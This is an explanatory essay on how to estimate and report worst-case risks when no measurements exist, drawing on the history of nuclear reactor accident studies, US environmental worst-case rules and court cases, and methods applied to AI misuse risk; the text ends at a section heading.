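# Reporting model-based worst-case risk estimates when no measurements exist

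## What it means to estimate a worst case without data

A worst-case estimate is an estimate of harm made by setting the uncertain inputs to their most harmful plausible values. Analysts often make one when a decision is due and the harmful event has never happened, for example before a utility builds the first large reactor near a city, or before a company releases an AI model that might help somebody make a weapon. Analysts have no accident records to count, but someone must still report a number or explain why no number is possible. A review panel from outside the team that made the estimate must decide whether to rely on it.

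The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reactor engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary for worst-case estimates comes from their field.

### Hazard, risk and bounds

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which also includes the likelihood that the source will do actual damage. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth. Analysts still use this distinction, but it is easy to lose with AI. Developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at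 which they have said they will add safeguards or withhold a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are.

Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. They disliked the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it gives the same value to a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death, which nobody would treat alike. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. On logarithmic scales, the curve has two limits: the maximum possible damage and the probability of any damage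 at all.

An analyst can try to put a bound on either the probability or the harm, meaning a value that the analyst argues the true one does not exceed. For example, a tank that holds ten tonnes of gas cannot leak more than ten tonnes. This is a bound on harm, and it doesn't limit how often tanks leak. An estimate of "less than once in a thousand years" is a bound on probability, whatever the number of people who would die.

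A worst-case estimate is weaker than a bound, because a worse outcome that the analyst thought implausible may still happen. A best estimate uses the inputs the analyst thinks most likely and comes with a statement of its uncertainty. Analysts and reviewers argue largely about what "plausible" means. Some members of a National Academies committee that reviewed the methods of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the agency to hold every default assumption to two equal standards, scientific plausibility and caution on behalf of public health, but how to combine the two was controversial.

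### The formula, and what happens when every input is pessimistic

Most of the later estimates share one formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give it for AI, and reactor studies used the same logic decades earlier:

expected harm per year = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts or initiating events in a year, P is the probability that every step from one of these to the harm succeeds, and H is the harm if all the steps succeed. P is usually a product too. For three steps, P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have.

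In an invented example, a company wants to store a toxic gas near a village of 2,000 people, at a kind of site that nobody has run before. For each input, its analysts write down a middle value, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and a 95th percentile, which they are 95 per cent sure the true value does not exceed.

| Input | Middle value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
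| Chance that the automatic shut-off fails | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Chance that gas then reaches the village before people leave | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Deaths if it does | 50 | 250 |
| Product (expected deaths per year) | 0.004 | 2.5 |

The middle values give 0.004 deaths a year, and the pessimistic column gives 2.5, which is 625 times as many. The middle estimate would mean fifty deaths at once about every 12,500 years, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted the curve as well as the product.

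Reporting 2.5 deaths a year as the 95th-percentile result would be wrong, because the total gets that high only if all four inputs turn out badly together, or if a few turn out even worse. Suppose the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same standard deviation. Each input's 95th percentile is then 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the four pessimistic values together are 4 × 1.645 = 6.58 of these standard deviations above the median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 = 2 times that of a single input, because independent errors partly cancel. The product of the four pessimistic values is therefore 6.58 / 2 = 3.29 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.95th percentile. The analysts' own beliefs imply roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance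 that the risk is that high. The actual 95th percentile is 0.1 deaths a year, a twenty-fifth of that product.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, described in general terms how multiplying upper-percentile values of independent inputs gives a still higher percentile of the result, by a margin that depends on the number of inputs. The EPA's target for toxic waste sites was that, after clean-up, no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people who might be exposed would face a cancer risk above its goal. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the agency then issued guidance that compounded cautious assumptions and so required far more clean-up than that target did.

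The stacked number still has some use, and analysts more easily forget errors in the other direction. The calculation above assumes the inputs are independent, but a company that skimps on maintenance will have both more frequent leaks and more shut-off failures. In the extreme case where one hidden cause drives all four inputs, the product of the 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product. Murray and colleagues give an example from AI. If testers fail to get the best performance out of a model (weak capability elicitation), every input that depends on the test results will be too low.

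The middle column also understates the average risk. Because the distributions are skewed, the average of the product is about 0.027 deaths a year, nearly seven times the product of the middle values. The analysts may also have missed a route an attacker could take. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model understates the chance of success if it counts only one of several ways to complete a step. For example, two independent routes that each work 2 per cent of the time give an attacker an almost 4 per cent chance of success.

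The percentiles are also less reliable than they look. *When input distributions are unknown* notes that data are often so sparse that analysts must assume the shape of the input distributions. The "99.95th percentile" holds for lognormal curves that analysts assumed without measurements.

### What quiet years can prove

Sometimes the only evidence is that nothing has happened yet. If an event has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so fifty years without the event give a limit of about 6 per cent a year. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for n above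 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

That is a bound and should not be reported as a best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that has treated 50 patients under a new procedure without a preventable death. The rule of three gives a limit of 6 per cent, while their own best-estimate formula, 2/(5n), gives 0.8 per cent. They also warn that multiplying several rule-of-three limits together creates the compounding problem again.

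Years without an accident can rule out only fairly frequent disasters. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Showing from an accident-free record alone that a risk is below those levels would take 30,000 and three million plant-years respectively. Critics said that no list of accident scenarios is ever complete, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing an extra category for everything nobody had thought of. They based its probability partly on the fact that no such accident had yet occurred. That is sensible, but by the same arithmetic, 300 accident-free plant-years alone can't bring the upper limit on that probability below about 1 per cent a year.

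Other knowledge can lower the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the risk. If doctors start from the old agent's known reaction rate of about 0.15 per cent and expect the new agent to be broadly similar, the upper limit falls to 0.11 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from the belief that the two agents are alike, so a reviewer should examine that belief.

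Winkler and colleagues also describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate gives a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gives 5.3 per cent. The seemingly careful choice made the disorder look less likely because it assumed more false alarms. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution instead of an arbitrary worst case. That seems right for inputs to a further calculation. A panel with a yes-or-no decision may reasonably ask for a worst case as well, as long as it knows which worst case it has been given.

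All of this assumes a constant rate, and a new technology breaks that assumption. Fifty years without a certain kind of attack are evidence about the risk from attackers with the tools of those years. If a new tool changes the odds, the count of years without an attack starts again. After two years with the tool and no attack, the exact 95 per cent upper limit on the annual probability of an attack is 78 per cent, which is too high to be useful. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. That bound covers the recent past but has little bearing on what a model released last month might add.

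### Substitutes for measurement

Analysts who cannot measure the event look for a comparison case, something already known against which to check the estimate. They have five main substitutes for direct measurement:

- Tests of components. Nobody can cause fifty disasters to collect data, but an engineer can open and close a valve ten thousand times. For AI-assisted hacking, Anterola and colleagues use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They call it the best public proxy available, and not a direct estimate of success against real targets.
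- Similar hazards. To estimate how often a turbine will trip at one power plant, Kaplan and Garrick combine general engineering knowledge, the records of similar plants and the plant's own short history. Someone has to decide which plants count as similar.
- Natural experiments, where nature or history has already run something like the process, sometimes under harsher conditions than anyone now proposes.
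- A second model, built independently. Disagreement between the two is informative. Agreement is less so, because, as Murray and colleagues say of their own checks, both methods can be wrong.
- Expert judgement, preferably through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers from specialists.

Expert judgement is the easiest kind of estimate to obtain but the hardest to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that, if present trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Those are very different events, since a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. There is also no past record of AI catastrophes to check the answers against.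 The study is therefore good evidence of what specialists believe but a weak measurement of the risk.

### Uplift and marginal risk

When the concern is that a product will help people do harm, the risk it adds matters as well as the total risk. Uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with access to an AI system than with other tools alone. Marginal risk is the risk that the product adds to what already exists, calculated as the formula's result with the product minus its result without it.

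Suppose 20 groups a year attempt some attack, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a success kills 500 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate, the expected toll rises to 20, so the model's marginal risk is 10 deaths a year. But if another 20 groups also try because of the model, the expected toll is 40 and the marginal risk is 30. An experiment that measured only how much better each group performed would miss most of that increase.

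The result then depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the previous model's risk, each increase looks small, but the risk reaches 2.6 times its original level.

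### What a review panel needs to see

The panel first needs a scenario that specifies who or what starts it, which steps follow, and where the harm stops. An estimate for a leak that gets past the shut-off and reaches the village can be broken into steps and checked, unlike one for "a gas accident". The panel also needs a number rather than an adjective. Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts qualitative assessments, which call a risk "small" or "bigger than" another, with quantitative ones that compute both probability and consequences. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns from it.

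The assumptions come next, each with its evidence and the direction in which it probably errs. The word "conservative" doesn't make that direction clear. Anterola and colleagues call their model conservative about the number of attacks, where it may understate harm, but they also call it conservative to ignore AI's help to defenders, which overstates harm. In its policy on probabilistic analysis, the EPA asks for clarity, consistency, transparency and reproducibility. Reproducibility is probably the most useful of these to a panel, because reviewers who can rerun a calculation can try their own values.

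Reviewers can catch bad inputs if they see them one at a time. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This test used one reviewer in a field with plenty of incident data, so a panel reviewing probabilities for an unprecedented event should expect to do worse.

The panel also needs a list of what the analysts left out, including any quantity they declined to estimate. Anterola and colleagues, for example, applied their method to biological misuse and found the evidence too weak to support an estimate. Reporting that finding is legitimate and more useful than giving an unsupported number.

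Finally, reviewers should know what would change the estimate and whether their decision would change with it. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues estimate that open public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm. Many of the inputs are their own judgements, and the baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also have AI. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, about $18 billion from more skilled attackers would remain, still far above the $1 billion that the paper uses as its reference point for catastrophic harm. A panel could therefore doubt the $68 billion and still accept that open access would exceed the reference point, unless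 it also doubted the $18 billion.

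## Reactor accident estimates before there were accidents, 1957 to 1990

The first large estimate of this kind arose from the difficulty of insuring nuclear plants. American companies were reluctant to build them without cover against a catastrophe, and private insurers would offer no more than $60 million. Congress was considering a law, later known as the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million. Before Congress acted, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory.

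### The worst case of 1957

Brookhaven's scientists finished the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* in March 1957. It became known as WASH-740, after its AEC label. They worked through three accidents. The worst caused up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage outside the plant, according to Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of American nuclear regulation. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, gives the site as 30 miles upwind of a major city. The inputs were of quite different kinds:

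| Input | Assumption in the worst case | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor size | 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 of electricity | Meant as typical |
| Site | 30 miles upwind of a major city | Meant as typical |
| Radioactive material in the core | Follows from the reactor's power and running time | Physics |
| Share that escapes | Half | Chosen for pessimism |
| Containment (the sealed building around the reactor) | None | Chosen for pessimism |
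| Weather | The worst for people downwind | Chosen for pessimism |
| Spread of the material and doses | Calculated, partly from bomb-test fallout | Physics with borrowed data |

The scientists assumed, without working out how, that half the core got into the air as fine particles. They also assumed the worst weather and no containment. They were stacking pessimistic inputs, as described earlier, but without giving a percentile for each one.

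Even so, the result was not an upper limit. The scientists modeled a reactor that was meant to be typical, but it was soon small compared with new ones. By the mid-1960s utilities were building plants of more than 500 electrical megawatts. A larger reactor holds more radioactive material, so an accident could release more.

The probability came from asking people. The AEC polled experts and reported a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor-year, which Walker calls an educated guess. Some of the experts refused to give a figure, because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could know it, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. For a fleet of 100 reactors and 3,400 deaths per accident, the top gives 3.4 expected deaths a year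 and the bottom about one death in 3,000 years. (Both are too high, since most major accidents would fall short of the worst case.)

WASH-740 had little effect on the law. Congress approved the $500 million in public insurance with little debate. Together with private insurance, this would have covered 8 per cent of the worst-case damage WASH-740 estimated.

### The unpublished revision, 1964 to 1973

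The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before seeking an extension, and Commissioner James Ramey agreed. Some AEC staff expected the update to estimate less severe consequences because reactors now had better safety systems. But Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned the committee that applying the same methods to larger reactors might produce more severe estimates.

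Kenneth Downes, who led the work at Brookhaven, defined the accident to be studied as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". This test was harsher than plausibility because it required proof that the safety equipment would work, and there was too little operating experience for anyone to prove that. His team therefore assumed that every safety system failed in a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity. In their scenario, the core melted and fell to the bottom of its steel vessel, and radioactive material escaped through a large hole in the containment.

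One estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the figures were very uncertain and sure to cause alarm. Other estimates also changed. In December 1964 the scientists expected consequences 40 to 100 times worse than the 1957 estimate, but by late January they put the damage at $17 billion, about two and a half times the 1957 figure.

The AEC needed a severe worst case to justify extending the insurance, but it feared what opponents, especially the coal lobby, would do with the figures. If it assumed that containment worked, so little radioactivity would escape that the insurance would look unnecessary. Stanley Szawlewicz, from the division that developed civilian reactors, suggested studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards" instead. The steering committee never took this up. Without probabilities,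 it would have been hard to decide how far short of the worst case to stop.

Probabilities were also hard to estimate. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts had data from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. They were 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year, which is what the rule of three gives for 1,500 years without one. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that a limit that high would allow two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, was between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per reactor-year. The two don't conflict, since the first is only an upper limit, but the AEC's regulatory staff found both estimates useless.

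Industry reviewers who saw the drafts in early 1965 urged the AEC to reduce them to a few bland phrases. Commissioner John Palfrey at first wanted to publish. He told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for reactor manufacturers to bear. He later gave way. On 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter instead of the study. He wrote that a major accident now looked less likely than in 1957, that its consequences could be "substantially more", and that this strengthened the case for the insurance. The letter gave none of Brookhaven's figures. Congress extended the act for ten years. The anti-nuclear campaigner David Pesonen asked for the study that summer, and Palfrey eventually replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". No American rule required agencies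 to analyse worst cases until 1978.

Walker argues that the AEC withheld no vital engineering insight, since the revision mostly confirmed that a bigger reactor would have a bigger accident. He still calls the decision inept and ill-advised, partly because so many people knew about the work. The missing figures mattered more to a committee setting an insurance limit, because "substantially more" could have meant twice as much or a hundred times as much.

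In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the revision. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Then Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue. The AEC's leaders concluded they had no choice but to release the revision, and it came out in 1973, eight years after Brookhaven drafted it.

### WASH-1400 and how it built its number

The promised new study became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it from 1972, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day with nearly 60 experts. AEC leaders hoped it would replace WASH-740, but Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited Rasmussen, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

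The Reactor Safety Study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. The team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one event, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces back everything that could have caused it, joining the causes with "and" gates, where all of them must happen, and "or" gates, where one is enough. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes the two as the same logic run in opposite directions. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

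The numbers below are invented and much simpler than the study's own, but the steps are the same:

1. A small pipe breaks and the reactor starts to lose cooling water. The chance is 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.
2. Emergency cooling must start. Its fault tree has two branches: it fails if both of its pumps fail, or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The power supply fails 2 times in 10,000. Together that makes 3 in 10,000.
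3. If emergency cooling fails, the core melts. The chance of reaching this point is 1/1,000 × 3/10,000, or 3 in 10 million per reactor-year.
4. The containment fails in one melt out of ten, which leaves 3 in 100 million for a large release.

The team grouped such outcomes into release categories, each with a probability and the share of the core's radioactivity released. According to the NRC, each category also had other details, including the timing and height of the release and the warning time for evacuation. A second model then calculated the harm. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a melt gives the total probability of a melt.

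The pump and power figures are the component failure data. The team took them from records of the same or similar parts where it could, and otherwise from models or engineering judgement. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as the same maintenance mistake, disables both pumps. If one pump failure in ten were of this kind, both pumps would fail about 1 time in 1,000, and the chance of a melt would more than quadruple, although each pump would be as reliable as before.

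The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, which surprised the team that wrote it. Many regulators had long assumed 1 in a million. At the draft's rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have a melt about every 17 years. According to Wellock, the main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe breaks that designers had prepared for. The best argument for the method is that working through the parts moved attention to the right problems, even though nobody could check the total. At one type of reactor, the largest contributor was a problem with a check valve, which engineers had already dealt with by the time of the 1978 review.

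Ramey had expanded the study's plan to include a comparison with everyday risks, partly for public relations. In the executive summary, the NRC reported that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Its charts compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from fires, air crashes, earthquakes and dam failures, and the curve for reactors lay close to the one for meteorites. But the reactor figures came from a model whose errors nobody knew well, whereas the air crash figures came from counts of actual crashes.

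The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident, as stated in a footnote. *All About Meltdowns*, a page by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, gives the worst case in WASH-1400 as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers. By those figures, the charts left out more than nine deaths in ten. The prompt deaths are also close to the 3,400 of 1957, so on that measure the new study barely changed the worst case, though it added a probability.

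### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Representative Morris Udall held hearings on WASH-1400 and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC set up a technical review panel instead, with seven members under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel included both critics and defenders of the study, and its review took a year.

Lewis and colleagues found the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience alone, about 1 in 100 after some 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors. Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low. The WASH-1400 team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look larger,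 and had handled common-cause failures badly, which probably made it look smaller. The reviewers were certain that the study "greatly understated" its margins of error. They blamed sparse data and poor statistics, including some incorrect methods that the team had invented. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed.

The panel criticized the reporting just as strongly. It found the calculations almost impossible to follow, which had severely hampered peer review. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and lent itself to misuse. The panel held both commenters and NRC staff responsible for the poor conditions for review. Useful criticism had been lost among comments from people with no expertise, and some staff had developed a "siege mentality". Where data were inadequate, the panel recommended that analysts state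 the limits of knowledge and not be pressured to quantify anything beyond a bound.

In its response on 18 January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, accepted that the peer review had been inadequate and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures. Newspapers reported this as a rejection of the whole study, although the panel had not rejected all of it.

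Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps feeding its secondary cooling system had stopped, and the backup pumps did not deliver water. A relief valve opened and then stuck, so cooling water kept escaping while the operators' controls showed the valve as closed. The operators misread the situation and later shut down the main cooling pumps. The public received no significant dose of radiation. The accident was a small leak made much worse by human error, the kind that WASH-1400 had singled out. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not reflect that finding.

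The accident supports the study's list of what could go wrong more strongly than it supports the estimated rate of meltdowns. If the true rate was 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in about 300 reactor-years was under 2 per cent. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute argued, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that WASH-1400 was too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all. At four times the rate, the chance would still have been only about 7 per cent. The accident could still have been bad luck, and the study had examined only two plants, neither of them Three Mile Island. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

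### NUREG-1150 and the questioning of experts

The NRC's replacement, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. Because nobody can calculate the frequency of core damage with certainty, the NRC wrote, it reported a distribution for each plant, with the mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Giving a distribution instead of a single number met the Lewis panel's main complaint. The NRC also asked for a peer review of the methods, safety insights and conclusions in the 1989 draft.

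Some of the inputs depended on questions that no test had settled, such as whether a containment would survive the burst of pressure when a molten core broke through its vessel. The NRC used expert elicitation for these. Specialists were first trained to express their beliefs as probabilities. They heard the evidence together, went away to work on the problem, and then gave their distributions separately, with reasons. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weight for each expert. Later readers could at least see who had disagreed and why, which the 1957 poll had not allowed.

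Giving the experts equal weight treats them as equally good at this. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed testing them, in a method he set out fully in 1991. Each expert answers questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by luck. If six true values fall outside, three at each end, and the rest split evenly around the medians, the score is about 0.1. If twelve do, six at each end, it is about one in a million. Cooke weighted each expert by this score multiplied by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and gave no weight to experts whose calibration score fell below a cut-off.

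This at least provides some check on the expert, but the check is only as good as the resemblance between the test questions and the real one. For example, an engineer who knows how often valves stick may still be badly wrong about molten fuel.

In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their average estimates differed widely at many sites. Much of the gap came from one of the five ground-shaking specialists in the Livermore study. In 1997 a committee led by Budnitz concluded that such disagreements often came more from procedure than from science. It recommended that peer reviewers follow a study from the start and judge how the analysts gather and combine opinions, as well as the final result. The Lewis panel, by contrast, had to review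 a finished report that it could barely follow.

Later studies of consequences produced very different estimates. In 1982, calculations at Sandia National Laboratories for the NRC gave a peak of about 100,000 early deaths for a site in New Jersey, assuming a very large release and the worst weather. That was more than double the 45,000 in the suppressed revision. In 2012 the NRC published best estimates for Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied. It modelled smaller and slower releases than the early studies had, so people had time to leave, and the risk of early death was essentially zero. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2012 analysts followed selected accidents that they thought likely enough to matter and assumed that nearly everyone nearby would evacuate.

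## The American rule that required a worst-case analysis, 1978 to 2025

In January 1970, less than five years after the AEC withheld Brookhaven's figures, President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act. Before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency now had to publish an environmental impact statement describing the effects and the alternatives. The Act requires disclosure, as recent laws on AI developers largely do, and an agency that has described the harm may still go ahead. Congress did not specify what an agency should write when it doesn't know what the harm will be.

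The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, filled this gap with binding regulations in November 1978. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, covered missing information. An agency first had to say that the information was missing. If the information was essential to choosing among alternatives, the agency had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

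The council added the part about probability after commenters on its draft complained that remote disasters would get too much attention. Agencies then had to answer all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, at least for the worst scenario. In 1981 the council also told agencies to describe a range of milder, more likely outcomes, a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve. But it gave agencies no method, and most of them ignored the rule at first. The council reviewed impact statements in 1980 and found that they "rarely even address this requirement".

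### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). A company and the city of Galveston, Texas, wanted to build an oil terminal inside Galveston Bay for supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons. Tankers already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay, but they averaged 50,000 tons. Fish that spend part of their lives in the bay supported 98 per cent of the state's commercial fishing industry. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the construction, predicted in its impact statement that any substantial spill might be severe locally but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole.

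The Corps had modelled an average spill for 24 hours. Even the trial judge, who upheld the statement, noted that this model could not support a conclusion about "any spill". The Corps had also left out the extra coal and grain ships that a deeper channel would attract, so it had underestimated the chance of a collision. The appeal judges doubted that the Corps had done much of the analysis itself. A consulting firm hired by the applicants, which had a stake in the project, seemed to have written most of the statement.

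The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to study the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo. The Corps replied that such an accident was too remote to matter. Both sides agreed that nobody could reliably model the spilled oil beyond 24 hours. The Fifth Circuit held that the Corps still had to study it. Under the rule, an official could give a remote disaster little weight after reading how improbable it was, but the agency couldn't leave it out. The Corps could extend its estimate beyond that point using what it knew about the bay's tides and currents. It needed a body of information to start from, but the judges would not hold the projection to the standard they applied to the rest of the statement.

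They set two limits in a footnote. An agency could ignore "phantasmagoria" that had no firm basis in evidence and disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely.

A total cargo loss is a fairly easy worst case to define, because the size of the ship limits how much can spill. The damage also depends on the weather and the season.

### Herbicides in the Oregon forests

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had a harder case in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983). The Bureau of Land Management sprayed herbicides on Oregon forests to kill plants that competed with conifers, and scientists were unsure whether some of the chemicals, particularly 2,4-D, could cause cancer. Everyone in the Galveston case had agreed that losing a whole cargo could be catastrophic, but the Oregon spraying might have been harmless. The judges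 required a worst-case analysis even though nobody knew the probability of any harm.

A lower court had already ordered the Bureau to produce such an analysis, and it wrote one for its Eugene district, where it planned to spray 6,000 to 7,000 acres in 1983. It worked in three steps:

1. For each herbicide, it took the "no observed effect" level, a dose at which test subjects had shown no toxic effects.
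2. It calculated the highest doses that sprayers and people living nearby might receive, assuming that everyone obeyed the labels and regulations.
3. It compared the two and concluded that the spraying posed no danger to human health.

The Bureau assumed high doses but admitted that nobody had proved the "no observed effect" levels safe with regard to cancer or genetic damage. Its worst case therefore left out the harm in dispute. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Watt* (1983), Judge Robert Belloni of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled that the worst result of spraying a chemical that may cause cancer is that it does cause cancer. The Bureau had to assume this, discuss the consequences for the public, and then evaluate how probable the assumption was in light of all the evidence. It could then explain why it thought cancer "extremely unlikely".

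The Bureau protested that without data linking doses to cancers, any projection would be "pure fantasy". Belloni found that some credible scientists believed the herbicides might cause cancer at any dose, and he told the Bureau to assume this only for the worst case. The following year, in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit upheld his ruling and extended the ban to all the spraying until the agencies complied.

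The Bureau's objection was weaker than it sounds, because an analyst can calculate a pessimistic estimate from very little data. In a made-up example, fifty animals receive a herbicide and none gets cancer. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per cent on the risk at that dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, and people are no more sensitive than the animals, someone who receives a ten-thousandth of the dose faces a risk of at most about 6 in a million. The analyst can also state how likely it is that the chemical causes cancer at all. The assumptions about dose and sensitivity are open to challenge, but a reviewer can see them and try others.

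Agencies learned to write such analyses. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described one by the Forest Service for Northern California, in which officials assumed that seven of 13 approved herbicides could cause cancer. In their scenario, a helicopter sprayed someone by mistake, and the same person then took in more herbicide from contaminated food and water and from crossing treated ground. An official said that most residents would receive less than a ten-thousandth of the dose that had caused illness in laboratory studies. The scenario again stacks pessimistic inputs, and readers need the official's estimate for most residents to make sense of it.

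### The case against the rule, and for it

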